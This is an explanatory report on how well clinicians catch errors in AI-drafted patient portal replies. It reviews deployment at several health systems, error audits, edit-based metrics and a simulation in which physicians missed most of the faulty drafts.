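# How reliable is clinician review of AI-drafted patient portal messages

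## How AI drafts enter the inbox and what the clinician is asked to check

A patient portal is a website or app, linked to the health record, where patients read test results, book visits and write to their care team. Their messages go to an inbox in the electronic health record, where physicians, nurses and other staff answer them. Since 2023, many health systems in the United States have added a large language model that drafts replies to these messages. A clinician sees the draft and can correct it, rewrite it or discard it. The reply reaches the patient only when the clinician sends it, under the clinician's own name.

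The clinician's final sign-off is the main safeguard against a bad draft, but its reliability is fairly hard to measure. The easiest figures to collect are how often clinicians use drafts and how much they change them, and neither shows how reliably clinicians catch bad drafts.

### The path of one message

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest early account of the process, from Stanford, where 162 clinicians tried the tool for five weeks in July and August 2023. Stanford passed each incoming patient message to Epic, the company that makes its record system. A cheap model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, classified the message as general, results, medications or paperwork. The category determined the prompt, or written instructions, for a second model, GPT-4, which wrote the draft. GPT-4 also received the patient's message,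 the last clinic note and a few items from the chart, such as age, department and allergies.

In the pilot, messages got no draft if they were in a language other than English, had attachments, or had been sent by someone else on the patient's behalf. Of the 12,844 messages that clinicians answered, 75% had a draft.

The clinician then opened the message and saw the draft, with options to start from it or from a blank reply. Choosing the draft opened it for editing. Clinicians could also ignore both options and reply in the ordinary way, or handle the message without writing back, since many messages need no written answer. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that at a large New York health system in 2023 and 2024, the tool drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that got no reply. The drafts for those unanswered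 messages only gave clinicians more text to read.

*Less Typing and Forwarding, More Caring* (Snider, 2026) describes a later, more elaborate system at Emory Healthcare, which moved to GPT-5.1 in April 2026. The system has 16 message categories, and one message can fall into several. Each category has its own "snippets", which are short instructions or pieces of chart data. For instance, a question about changing a medicine after a test result pulls in the snippets for both medications and results.

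The amount of chart information the model receives varies by site, and this probably matters to the reviewer as much as which model is used. At UCHealth in Colorado, English, Laughlin and colleagues (2024), in *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages*, added the assessment and plan from the recipient's last progress note to the model's input. Their model had no information about the clinic's specialty. When one patient reported a thin yellowish discharge from a nostril, the draft suggested a possible cerebrospinal fluid leak, which might have suited a neurosurgery clinic but was out of place in this one. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, which was set in primary care, the model had the patient's medications but not the clinic notes.

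Epic's drafts still use only selected parts of the record. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's drafts for 51 messages from early 2026 with those of two in-house Mayo Clinic systems that could search the whole hospital record and a radiation oncology database. Six clinicians, who did not know which system wrote each draft, gave Epic's drafts a mean of 2.95 out of 5 for overall quality and the in-house drafts 4.27 and 4.39. The systems also differed in their design and prompts, so the extra data may explain only part of the difference.

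People in several roles review the drafts. At Stanford, the reviewers were physicians, advanced practice practitioners (such as nurse practitioners), nurses and clinical pharmacists. Colorado included medical assistants. Emory opens the tool to physicians, advanced practice providers and nurses after they take a training course, pass a quiz and attest that they understand the limits of AI. These reviewers differ in what they know and what they are allowed to decide. In the Mayo comparison, the one registered nurse often commented that the treating physician should see a reply before it was sent.

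Confidence in the tool also differs by role. In Colorado, 8 of 12 nurses agreed that it carried minimal risk of giving incorrect information, compared with 12 of 43 physicians and advanced practice clinicians and 2 of 14 medical assistants. English and colleagues suggest that the groups may see different messages, with the complex ones going to physicians. If so, the nurses could be right about their own messages. They may also have looked less hard for errors, and a survey of opinions cannot distinguish between these explanations.

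### Why health systems adopted the tools, and how many have

AI drafts were introduced because patients were sending more messages. Jane Long and colleagues at New York University, writing in *JAMA* in June 2026, analyzed 140 million patient records from hospitals and clinics that use Epic. Messages from patients rose 153%, from 0.99 per patient per year in 2020 to 2.50 in 2025, as HealthDay (2026) reported. Telephone calls fell by only 6% over the period and office visits recovered from the pandemic, according to NYU Langone Health, so most of the messages added to existing work. At Emory, patients sent about 173,000 requests for medical advice in December 2023 and 268,000 in December 2025.

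Clinicians often answer portal messages after hours and without pay, and Garcia and colleagues describe portal messaging as a leading factor in clinician burnout. A tool that produces a passable first draft in seconds is appealing under that pressure, but clinicians must also check the drafts under the same pressure.

In the most recent survey of adoption, by the market research firm Eliciting Insights, 36% of 120 US health systems used AI to draft replies to patients (Asser, *Where AI Adoption Is Growing for Health Systems*, March 2026). That was up 80% in a year, which implies a share of about 20% in 2025. Use among individual physicians was lower, at 19% in early 2026, up from 9% in 2024, according to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Both figures can be right because a health system may turn the tool on in only a few clinics,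 and physicians who have it may not use it.

In August 2024, Epic said 150 health systems and medical groups were using its drafting tool, which was producing a million drafts a month (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic touts new AI applications to streamline charting*). Epic more recently claimed that over 85% of its customers use its AI (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*, 2026), but that figure covers every AI feature the company sells, so it doesn't show how many customers use drafted replies.

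### A faulty draft

A draft is faulty if it contains a false statement or leaves out something the patient needs for safety (an omission). A hypothetical case shows how differently these two faults look to a reviewer.

Suppose a patient takes apixaban, a blood thinner. She writes that her knee has hurt since a weekend of gardening, and asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her apixaban. At the end she mentions that her stools have been black for two days. The model produces this draft, with letters added to mark the faults:

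> Thank you for reaching out, and I'm sorry to hear about your knee. Ibuprofen is safe to take with apixaban as long as you take it with food (A). Please keep taking your apixaban at 5 mg twice a day (B). Resting the knee and using an ice pack should also help. (C) Take care.

| Mark | Fault | What the reviewer needs in order to see it |
|---|---|---|
| A | False statement. Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in someone on apixaban, with or without food. | The text of the draft, and ordinary clinical knowledge of the two drugs |
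| B | Outdated statement. Her cardiologist lowered the dose to 2.5 mg by telephone last week. | The chart |
| C | Omission. Black stools in a patient on a blood thinner can mean internal bleeding, and she needs urgent assessment. | The patient's own message, and the clinical knowledge to recognize the danger |

A clinician can catch the false statement from the draft alone, because the sentence names both drugs. The outdated dose reads well and was correct a week earlier. If the model receives the last clinic note and the dose changed after that note, the model has only the old dose. Nothing in the draft reveals the omission. A reviewer who proofreads the draft carefully but checks nothing else will catch only the false statement, which is not the fault most likely to matter tonight.

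Real drafts contain the same mixture of errors. At Mayo, reviewers found one draft that mentioned a medicine missing from the patient's chart, which a reviewer would have to check the chart to notice. Another advised fasting before a prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test, an error that takes clinical knowledge to recognise. In a third case, all three systems recommended repeating the PSA test every six months, which is reasonable in general but was wrong for this patient. To catch that error, the reviewer needed the patient's history and the judgement to apply it. Cao and colleagues did not count errors systematically, so their examples cannot show how common such errors are.

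What a draft omits also depends on the health system's prompts. When Emory moved to GPT-5.1, staff found that drafts tended to add guidance in case symptoms got worse, so they wrote an instruction to leave out precautionary advice about urgent or emergency care unless another instruction calls for it. Under Emory's policy, staff should phone a patient whose message mentions symptoms that need investigation, and send a brief written reply only if nobody can reach the patient. The invented patient should therefore get a call, but only if somebody reads to the end of her message and notices the black stools, which would also have been enough to catch the omission in the draft.

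The clinician first has to decide whether a written reply is the right response and whether they are the right member of staff to send it. They then have to check that the draft's claims agree with current medical knowledge and the patient's current chart, and that the reply addresses everything in the message that bears on safety. They also correct the prose, but this is the smallest part of the job.

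### Use, editing and misses

Studies of AI drafts report several quantities that sound alike.

The *use rate* is the share of replies, or of drafts, in which the clinician started from the AI draft. Its value depends on the denominator. At Stanford, Garcia and colleagues divided each clinician's used drafts by that clinician's replies with a draft available, then averaged over clinicians, and got 20%. Pooling all the replies in the same data gives about 14%, because clinicians with many replies used drafts less often. English and colleagues instead divided by all the drafts the model produced. None of these figures measures whether the drafts were correct.

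The *edit rate* is the share of used drafts that the clinician changed at all before sending. *Edit distance* is the number of changes needed to turn the draft into the sent reply, commonly counted as single characters inserted, deleted or replaced. In the invented draft, correcting the dose from 5 mg to 2.5 mg takes two character changes, while deleting the polite opening sentence takes more than sixty. A clinician who cuts the pleasantries and leaves all three faults in place will therefore have a far higher edit distance than one who fixes only the dose.

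The *miss rate* is the share of faulty drafts that reviewers send without correcting the fault. If a clinician discards a faulty draft and writes a sound reply, it does not count as a miss. The miss rate is the measure that matters for safety, and the other three are poor substitutes.

The edit rate is a poor substitute for the miss rate because clinicians can change a draft without correcting its faults. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly every draft in live pilots needed changes before sending, but those changes may not have corrected the faults. For example, suppose clinicians review 100 AI drafts, ten of them faulty, and change 90 before sending. With that 90% edit rate, the miss rate would be zero if they corrected all ten faults, or 100% if they only shortened sentences and adjusted greetings.

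Clinicians edit drafts for many reasons besides correcting errors. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, some from scratch and some by editing AI drafts. The drafts were generally accurate, and one of the main kinds of editing was adapting generic answers to local practice and patients' expectations. The study also found occasional errors and signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, so a doctor can apparently edit a draft and still trust it too much.

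*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a Dartmouth study, measured how much a clinician would have to add to and delete from a draft to arrive at an expert's reply. For 300 real patient messages, only about 7% of the content in drafts from three small models, used without any adaptation, matched the expert's reply. These models were much weaker than the ones health systems now use. Most of a gap like that can come from differences in length, emphasis and taste rather than from false statements. The paper distinguishes the risk that drafts need so much editing that they save no time, which edit distance helps measure, from the risk that poor content goes to the patient unedited.

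A clinician may also send a draft unchanged after opening the chart, checking the dose and finding nothing to correct, so a lack of edits does not show a lack of review. Cao and colleagues similarly note that a draft that needs little editing may still add to the clinician's workload, because its facts may need to be verified.

Calculating a miss rate requires knowing which drafts were faulty, and a live clinic's record of clicks and edits does not contain that information. Researchers can plant faults in drafts before clinicians see them, or have experts review the drafts afterward for faults, using the patient's message and chart.

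## What is wrong with the drafts: audits of errors and omissions

Several research groups have audited AI drafts for errors. The most detailed audit is *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, by Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues at Stanford (2025). They collected patient messages from October 2024 to January 2025, along with the AI draft and the reply the clinician sent, and used them to build a list of possible errors and then a program to check drafts for them.

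### A list of 59 errors

Physicians and researchers who had studied AI drafts first listed the problems they commonly saw, producing 37 error codes. A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, then reviewed 1,000 messages with their drafts and replies, labelling errors with the existing codes and adding 13 new ones where none fitted. A physician merged duplicates, reorganized codes that were too broad and refined the list by hand on 100 example messages. The final list has 59 codes, grouped into 24 subdomains and five domains: clinical reasoning, communication quality and readability, privacy and security, bias and stigmatization, and accessibility.

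The codes vary greatly in how much they matter and how easy they are to spot. Any reviewer who reads the first line will notice "Incorrect Patient Name in Greeting". Someone who reads only the draft would miss a "Missed Escalation of Care", which would presumably cover the black stools in the invented apixaban message. Each counts as one error, with no weighting for harm. An earlier study of oncology drafts graded how dangerous each fault was, but none of the audits described here did.

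### How the program checks a draft

The checker works in two stages. In the first, a language model receives the patient's message, the draft, and data from the record, such as the last note and earlier messages in the thread. It classifies the draft as containing an error or not and, if it finds one, writes a short summary and an explanation. In the second stage, the model receives the full list of codes with their definitions and returns the ones that apply, each with a confidence score and a justification. The second stage runs only on drafts flagged in the first, so it cannot catch errors in a draft that the first stage wrongly passed.

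Chen and colleagues ran a baseline version with only this information and an enhanced version called Retrieval-Augmented Error Checking. The enhanced version also gets up to five similar past messages, with the replies that clinicians sent. To find them, the software converts every patient message into 768 numbers that represent its meaning, so that messages about similar things have similar numbers. It narrows the archive to messages that match on physician, department and specialty, then picks the closest. The old replies serve as background on how clinicians there have handled such requests, and the prompt includes no instruction to imitate them or compare the draft with them directly. A physician who looked at the retrieved examples for 56 messages found them helpful in 86% of cases.

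Local examples should help because some statements are errors only in a particular clinic. A draft that tells a patient to phone the front desk for a refill may be right in one department and wrong in another, where refills go through the pharmacy. General medical knowledge is not enough to tell which applies.

### How well the checker agreed with a physician

One board-certified physician then labelled the errors in 100 drafts, with access to information from the chart. The table shows how many drafts had at least one error of each kind according to the physician and according to each version of the checker.

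| Kind of error | Physician | Baseline checker | Enhanced checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 57 | 43 | 36 |
| Clinical reasoning | 54 | 43 | 36 |
| Communication quality and readability | 16 | 37 | 32 |
| Bias and stigmatization | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Privacy and security | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Accessibility | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues deliberately over-sampled drafts that the software had flagged, so the physician's finding of errors in 57 of these 100 drafts does not mean that 57% of all Stanford's drafts contained an error. The enhanced checker flagged 36% of the sample but only 20% of the full set of 1,570. However, it also passed many drafts in which the physician found errors. Since it flagged only 36 drafts in the sample, it must have passed at least 21 of those 57.

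The physician and the software checker also disagreed about what was wrong with the drafts. Almost every draft the physician faulted had an error of clinical reasoning, and relatively few had a communication problem. The physician marked many more workflow violations, where a draft departs from the way the clinic handles a request, than the checker did. Chen and colleagues attribute this to rules that staff know but don't always write down, which the checker sometimes missed even when the retrieved replies reflected them. The checker often flagged straightforward drafts as ambiguous or contradictory.

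*Precision* and *recall* measure agreement on individual errors. Precision is the share of the checker's labels that the physician also gave, and recall is the share of the physician's labels that the checker also gave.

| Level of detail | Precision, baseline | Precision, enhanced | Recall, baseline | Recall, enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain (5) | 0.467 | 0.595 | 0.575 | 0.644 |
| Subdomain (24) | 0.295 | 0.487 | 0.383 | 0.585 |
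| Error code (59) | 0.227 | 0.440 | 0.294 | 0.578 |

The physician assigned 102 error codes. The baseline checker found 30 of them and raised 102 false alarms. With five old local messages as examples, it found 59 and raised 75 false alarms. This was a large improvement, but the enhanced checker still missed 43 of the errors the physician identified, and the physician disagreed with more than half of the codes the checker assigned.

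Chen and colleagues also report that the physician and the baseline version of the checker gave exactly the same set of codes to 33 of 100 drafts, compared with 50 for the enhanced version. The physician found nothing wrong with 43 of the drafts, so a program that never flagged anything would have matched on 43, which is 10 more than the baseline and only 7 fewer than the enhanced version.

The standard relies on one physician's judgment, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and another physician might have marked different errors. The checker may still be a useful safeguard alongside the clinician, but its counts are only a rough guide to the errors in the drafts.

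### Errors in the drafts that clinicians chose to use

Chen and colleagues next ran the enhanced checker on all 1,570 drafts and compared those clinicians had used with those they had discarded. It counted 36 errors in 132 used drafts (0.27 per draft) and 989 errors in 1,438 discarded drafts (0.69 per draft). Clinicians apparently discard many of the worst drafts. The errors that fell most between discarded and used drafts were fairly conspicuous, including incomplete answers to the patient's question, another patient's data and the wrong name in the greeting.

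Some subtler clinical errors, however, were more common in used drafts than in unused ones. Missed escalation of care was 1.1 percentage points more common, incorrect guidelines or standards of care 0.9 points, and missed safety-net instructions, which tell patients what to do if they get worse, 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues had expected that clinicians would avoid drafts with obvious flaws but might miss errors of reasoning.

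That is plausible, but the numbers are much too small to show it. With only 36 errors in the used drafts, a difference of one percentage point is one or two errors at most, and the labels come from a checker that is often wrong about individual codes. A clinician who started from a draft may also have added the missing warning before sending it. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence of which faults remain for the reviewer once the obviously bad drafts are gone, and it can't be used to calculate a miss rate.

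### Comparing a draft with a clinician's own reply

The Dartmouth study by Seegmiller and colleagues, which compared drafts with experts' replies, avoids having to define an error at all. Its method counts sentences in three steps:

1. Split the clinician's reply into sentences.
2. For each sentence, look for content in the draft that the clinician would not have to rewrite. If the draft has it, count an *expected match* (EM). If it doesn't, count an *expected addition* (EA).
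3. Remove the matched content from the draft and count each remaining sentence as an *expected deletion* (ED).

A small language model trained on 450 hand-labelled examples makes the decision in the second step. It agreed with the human labels on 96% of 50 further examples.

Precision and recall now describe the draft:

- Precision = EM / (EM + ED), the share of the draft the clinician would keep.
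- Recall = EM / (EM + EA), the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers.
- Edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two.

Suppose a clinician's reply has five sentences. The draft covers three of them, so EM is 3 and EA is 2, and it has seven other sentences the clinician would cut, so ED is 7. Precision is 3/10, or 0.3, and recall is 3/5, or 0.6. The edit-F1 score is 2 × 0.3 × 0.6 / 0.9, which is 0.4. This is a harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower figure than the ordinary average of 0.45, so a long draft scores badly even when it contains most of what the clinician wanted. This matters because AI drafts are generally longer than clinicians' replies, as Guo and colleagues found in their review.

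Seegmiller and colleagues also calculated a looser score. They sorted sentences into eight themes, such as empathy, questions about symptoms, logistics and contingency plans, and checked only whether the draft and the reply covered the same themes. A draft and a reply that both say when to seek urgent help can match on theme even if they name different symptoms.

| Source of the draft | Content-level edit-F1 | Theme-level edit-F1 |
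|---|---|---|
| Three small models, averaged, with five methods of adapting them | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.45 to 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the themes listed in its prompt | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Another clinician | 0.24 | 0.62 |

The small models have seven or eight billion parameters, so it is practical for a hospital to run them on its own computers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model from Google, scored best among the three larger models in the study. The range for the small models covers 300 real patient messages and 100 partly synthetic ones, while the other two rows use only the partly synthetic messages.

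### Why a mismatch is not always an error

The last row of that table provides a human baseline for the others. A primary care physician and two primary care nurses each answered the same 40 messages, and the researchers scored each person's replies as if they were drafts for the others. The average score was 0.24, so by this measure a colleague's reply needed about as much editing as a draft from Gemini.

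One of the messages came from a patient with itchy eyes and congestion whose over-the-counter allergy medicine wasn't helping. One clinician expressed sympathy and asked which medicines the patient had tried and what had helped before. Another asked about fever, shortness of breath and new medications or supplements, and told the patient to phone for an appointment and to call the triage nurses if symptoms got worse. If the second reply were a draft and the first were the edited version, much of the draft would count as deleted, even though it could not reasonably be called wrong.

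Like edit distance, edit-F1 gives no extra weight to dangerous faults. A missing warning about internal bleeding counts as one addition, the same as a missing "thank you for your patience".

Seegmiller and colleagues estimated the editing load by comparing texts. They did not time clinicians at work, so the study did not measure whether drafts cost doctors time. Their health system did not permit the use of their models on live patient messages. Many readers have nonetheless taken the study to show that drafts do cost doctors time. Dartmouth's July 2026 news release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, reported that physicians may spend longer editing replies than writing them, though it later leaves the measurement of actual editing time to future work. Shryock (2026), in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, told readers of a trade magazine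 that the drafts often create more editing work than they save.

News accounts mention 146,000 conversations, but about 144,000 of those were training data, and the tests used 700 messages in all. By the paper's own estimate, the best models would reduce clinicians' edits by a modest 25% to 26%. That estimate assumes that additions and deletions take equal effort, but in the worked example, a clinician might delete all seven unwanted sentences in a few seconds and then need several minutes in the chart to write the two missing ones.

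### Missing questions and warnings

The Dartmouth results show more about what kind of content the drafts lacked. Without any adaptation, the small models gave a medical assessment in 89% of drafts and proposed a treatment plan in 82%, while clinicians did so in 34% and 19% of their replies. But clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of replies and about medications in 30%, while the models did so in 2% and 5% of drafts.

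Dartmouth describes a case in which a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medication. A physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer could reread the draft and find nothing false in it, because its fault was offering advice before asking her for more information.

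The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, though. Most of the clinicians' questions come from paid sessions in which the researchers asked them what they would write with unlimited time and gave them a separate text box for each theme, including symptom questions and medication questions. Of the 300 replies that clinicians had sent through the portal, only 5% asked about symptoms and 2% about medications. Real replies may contain so few questions because busy staff phone the patient or book a visit instead.

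Better prompts also help a good deal. When Seegmiller and colleagues listed the eight themes in the prompt for three larger 2025 models, the average theme score for symptom questions rose from 0.36 to 0.79. The score for medication questions rose from 0.16 to 0.37 but remained low. A health system that uses a newer model and a carefully written prompt may see far fewer missing questions than these figures suggest.

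Clinicians disagree even more about contingency plans, which tell the patient what to do if things go wrong. One or two of the three clinicians included such a plan for 53% of the 40 shared messages, and all three never did so for the same message. Some clinicians told the researchers that these plans burden patients more than they help. Emory's instruction to leave out most precautionary advice is consistent with that view. When Chen and colleagues' checker marks a draft for missed safety-net instructions, some reviewers would call the omission an error and others a reasonable choice. Reviewers have much less room to disagree when a draft ignores a danger sign that the patient has already described.

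### Polite drafts that do not answer the patient

Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025) used only human readers in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality*. Two primary care physicians at Ohio State read 201 drafts that Epic's tool had produced for real patient messages. The drafts came from GPT-3.5 during a pilot in 2023 and 2024, so the fault rates are out of date. The kinds of fault are still instructive, especially because the pilot team had already revised the prompts several times.

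The physicians judged how well each draft built rapport, gathered information, delivered information, arranged next steps and responded to emotion. Drafts did best on rapport, with strengths in 43% and limitations in 17%. They also did fairly well on next steps, with strengths in 36% and limitations in 19%. They did worst on delivering information, with strengths in 21% and limitations in 44%. Of the 201 drafts, 148 had at least one limitation.

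Lee and colleagues then examined the 89 drafts that delivered information poorly. Of these, 58 (about 29% of all 201 drafts) did not address what the patient wanted to know, 32 were wrong about how the clinic works, and 21 (about 10% of all drafts) contained information that at least one physician judged to be false. Some drafts had more than one of these faults.

One patient asked about donating a kidney, but the draft reply was about donating blood. Any reviewer who has read the patient's message should catch that. In another case, a patient requested a specific blood test and the AI drafted a reply agreeing to it, when the clinician should first have taken more history. That error is harder to catch because the reply is polite and direct and gives the patient what they asked for.

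The 10% figure may well be too low even for these drafts. The two physicians saw each draft next to the patient's message but had no access to the chart and assumed that any facts taken from it were correct, so they could not have noticed an outdated dose like the one in the apixaban example. Other early studies give quite different rates because they measure different things. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (2025) describes a simulation in which eye specialists judged between 54% and 90% of GPT-4's replies appropriate, depending on the subspecialty. The inappropriate replies generally had a wrong recommendation, incorrect information or missing information.

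Despite the faults they had recorded, Lee and colleagues' two reviewers would have used at least part of about half the drafts. They often disagreed about which drafts they would use for general messages, but agreed more closely for clerical messages, such as requests for paperwork or test results. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26 for general messages and 0.81 for clerical ones. At the end of the pilot, the physicians still participating voted unanimously against adopting the tool because reviewing and editing the drafts added to their mental effort and existing tools could do much the same job.

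Some of these problems also appear in much newer drafts. In Mayo's 2026 radiation oncology comparison, some reviewers commented that Epic's drafts acknowledged and reassured the patient without directly answering the question. Cao and colleagues suggest that this may be a cautious strategy to avoid unsupported recommendations, but the clinician still has to supply the answer. The six reviewers thought that about 28% of Epic's drafts needed no editing, compared with about 70% of those from the two in-house systems, which could search the full record. On a scale from 1 (no editing) to 4 (major editing), Epic's drafts averaged 2.38 and the in-house drafts 1.46 and 1.41.

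The in-house drafts' advantage over Epic's was largest for completeness and empathy and smaller for correctness. As messages got harder, completeness ratings fell clearly for Epic's drafts but hardly at all for the in-house ones. Cao and colleagues picked messages that needed clinical interpretation and excluded routine administrative requests, so the gap could be narrower across an ordinary inbox.

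The in-house system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average quality rating, yet it produced both the draft that mentioned a medicine missing from the patient's chart and the one that advised fasting before a PSA test. A draft that answers directly with details from the record is more useful, but it contains more claims to verify. If drafts keep improving in this direction, reviewers will probably see fewer evasive replies and proportionally more errors that they can find only by opening the chart.

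Clinicians may disagree about what counts as correct even when they have access to the patients' records, as the six reviewers did. The reviewers' average pairwise agreement was 0.61 for empathy but only 0.25 for correctness, on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Many disagreements were by a single point on a five-point scale, so the reviewers may have had similar overall impressions. But a single sentence can make a draft unsafe to send, and the low agreement on correctness means that the result of a review may depend on which clinician opens the message.

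## The MedStar simulation: 20 physicians and four faulty drafts

Joshua Biro, Raj Ratwani and colleagues tested how often clinicians who read a faulty draft correct it, using a simulation with 20 primary care physicians published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. The researchers came from Georgetown University, the Naval Research Laboratory and MedStar Health, a hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area. They knew in advance which drafts were faulty, so they could calculate a miss rate, which audits can't provide because they show only how many drafts are faulty.

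The physicians came from 13 clinical sites. Each read 18 invented patient messages with AI-drafted replies, edited the drafts as they saw fit and "sent" them. Four of the drafts were faulty. Afterwards the physicians answered a survey about the drafts. Biro and Ratwani explain in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* that MedStar wanted to understand the risks before introducing AI drafts in its clinics. Many of the physicians were therefore probably new to reviewing AI drafts.

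### The four faults

Two of the faults were objective inaccuracies and two were potentially harmful omissions.

| Fault in the draft | Kind of fault | What a correct reply needed |
|---|---|---|
| A typo in the name of a medicine | Inaccuracy | The right name |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Inaccuracy | The current recommendation for that patient |
| Too little urgency about a possible blood clot | Omission | An instruction to get examined the same day, or to go to an emergency department at once if the patient has chest pain or trouble breathing |
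| A child's possible diabetic ketoacidosis treated as a stomach bug | Omission | An instruction to take the child to emergency care immediately |

How much the typo matters depends on the word. A misspelt drug name is harmless if the patient can still tell which medicine the reply means, but dangerous if the misspelling produces the name of a different drug. Hydroxyzine, for example, is an antihistamine, while hydralazine lowers blood pressure. To catch the error in the vaccination advice, a reviewer has to know the current rule. US recommendations on COVID-19 vaccines have changed many times since 2021, and last year's advice reads as well as this year's. A busy physician may also remember the same outdated rule that the draft relies on.

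The other two faults involved medical emergencies. Dangerous blood clots often form in a deep vein of the leg, which may become swollen, painful, warm or red. Doctors can treat the clot with blood thinners, but if a piece breaks off first, it can travel to the lungs, block the blood flow there and kill the patient, sometimes within minutes. An ultrasound scan of the leg usually shows whether there is a clot, so the reply has to direct the patient to someone who can arrange one quickly. A draft that mentions clots and describes the symptoms correctly would still be unsafe if it suggested an appointment next week.

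Diabetic ketoacidosis develops when the body has too little insulin to use the sugar in the blood. The body burns fat instead, producing acids called ketones that build up in the blood. The excess sugar also draws water out of the body through the urine. A child with the condition becomes thirsty, dehydrated and tired, often vomits or has stomach pain, and may breathe fast and deeply. For many children this is the first sign of type 1 diabetes, so the parents and physician may have no reason to suspect diabetes. Without hospital treatment with insulin and fluids, the child can fall into a coma and die.

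According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, the child in the simulation had textbook signs of ketoacidosis, and the draft gave a generic response about stomach viruses. Stomach viruses also cause vomiting and stomach pain, and they are far more common. Great thirst, weight loss and frequent urination point towards ketoacidosis, since a child dehydrated by a stomach virus usually urinates less. A generic response may be accurate for a child with a virus, but it could lead this child's parents to wait a day or two for the illness to pass, when a finger-prick test would show within seconds that the child's blood sugar was high.

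To catch either emergency, the physician had to read the patient's message with an open mind and think of a danger that the draft had left out or played down. Chen and colleagues counted few errors in the drafts that clinicians used at Stanford, but among those errors, missed escalations of care and failures to consider other possible diagnoses were both relatively common.

### What the physicians sent

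Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each fault. Only five noticed the possible ketoacidosis. On average, a physician missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. One physician corrected all four, so the other 19 each sent at least one faulty reply.

These figures are slightly inconsistent. Fifteen misses for ketoacidosis and at least 13 for each of the other three faults make at least 54 misses out of 80, or 67.5%. The discrepancy is less than one reply, so "about two thirds" is a fair summary.

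epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 35% to 45% of the physicians, or seven to nine of the 20, sent each faulty draft entirely unedited. Since 13 to 15 physicians missed each fault, between four and eight edited the draft but left the fault in.

| What physicians did with a faulty draft | Physicians out of 20, for each draft |
|---|---|
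| Sent it untouched | 7 to 9 |
| Edited it but left the fault in | 4 to 8 |
| Corrected the fault | 5 to 7 |

Of the 20 physicians, 11 to 13 edited each faulty draft, but only five to seven corrected the fault. Every draft sent unedited kept its fault, and so did about half of the edited ones. A health system that audited only replies sent unedited would therefore overlook between a third and a half of the uncorrected faults.

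Some edits that left a fault in place may have been more than cosmetic. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 participants "insufficiently addressed" each fault, which could include physicians who noticed a problem but did too little about it. For example, a physician who changed "make an appointment" to "make an appointment this week" in the reply about the clot would have seen some danger, but the reply would still be unsafe. Such misses reflect a physician's judgement of risk as much as attention to the draft, and the researchers had to decide how much urgency was enough. A typo leaves much less room for argument, although a physician who saw a harmless misspelling might not have bothered to fix it.

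### What the physicians thought of the drafts

In the survey, 19 of the 20 physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful and 18 that they were trustworthy. Sixteen said the drafts reduced their cognitive workload. Fifteen considered them safe to use and 15 found them empathetic, but only 14 agreed that they were accurate.

Only one physician sent no faulty replies, so at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe, and at least 17 of the 18 who trusted them, had just sent at least one faulty reply. A health system will therefore learn little about the safety of AI drafts by asking its clinicians.

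Fourteen of the 18 drafts had no known fault, so a physician who judged the tool by its usual performance could reasonably call it helpful and even accurate. But one bad reply about a child with ketoacidosis matters more than many good replies to routine questions. The physicians' answers also do not show that trust caused the misses. Nearly everyone trusted the drafts and nearly everyone missed something, so there were too few sceptics to compare with the rest. Biro and Ratwani offer automation bias and automation complacency among the possible explanations, but the experiment did not test them.

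### No group wrote without drafts

All 20 physicians worked with AI drafts, so the simulation cannot show how many would have made the same mistakes without them. Fifteen failed to deal properly with the possible ketoacidosis. If another 20 physicians had answered the same message without a draft and four had missed it, the draft would seem to account for 11 of the 15 misses. If 12 had missed it, the draft would account for only three, and the main problem would be the difficulty of diagnosing a sick child from a short message.

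Whether the drafts caused the physicians' errors probably depends on the fault. A physician starting from a blank page would not reproduce the model's typo, though they might make one of their own. They could easily give outdated vaccination advice from memory. In the two emergencies, a fluent draft about a stomach virus may plausibly have steered physicians away from a diagnosis they would otherwise have considered, but the experiment can't show this because it had no comparison group.

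Other studies of AI in medicine have included a comparison. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on AI and clinical reasoning, including a mammography experiment in which inexperienced readers were 79.7% accurate when the AI's suggestions were correct and 19.8% accurate when they were wrong. Because the readers did well with correct suggestions, it is hard to blame their errors on lack of skill alone. Sánchez classes simulated reading experiments and trials that lack the necessary comparator as a "signal", a source of hypotheses rather than a demonstration. By that standard, the MedStar result is only a signal that AI drafts cause physicians to overlook emergencies.

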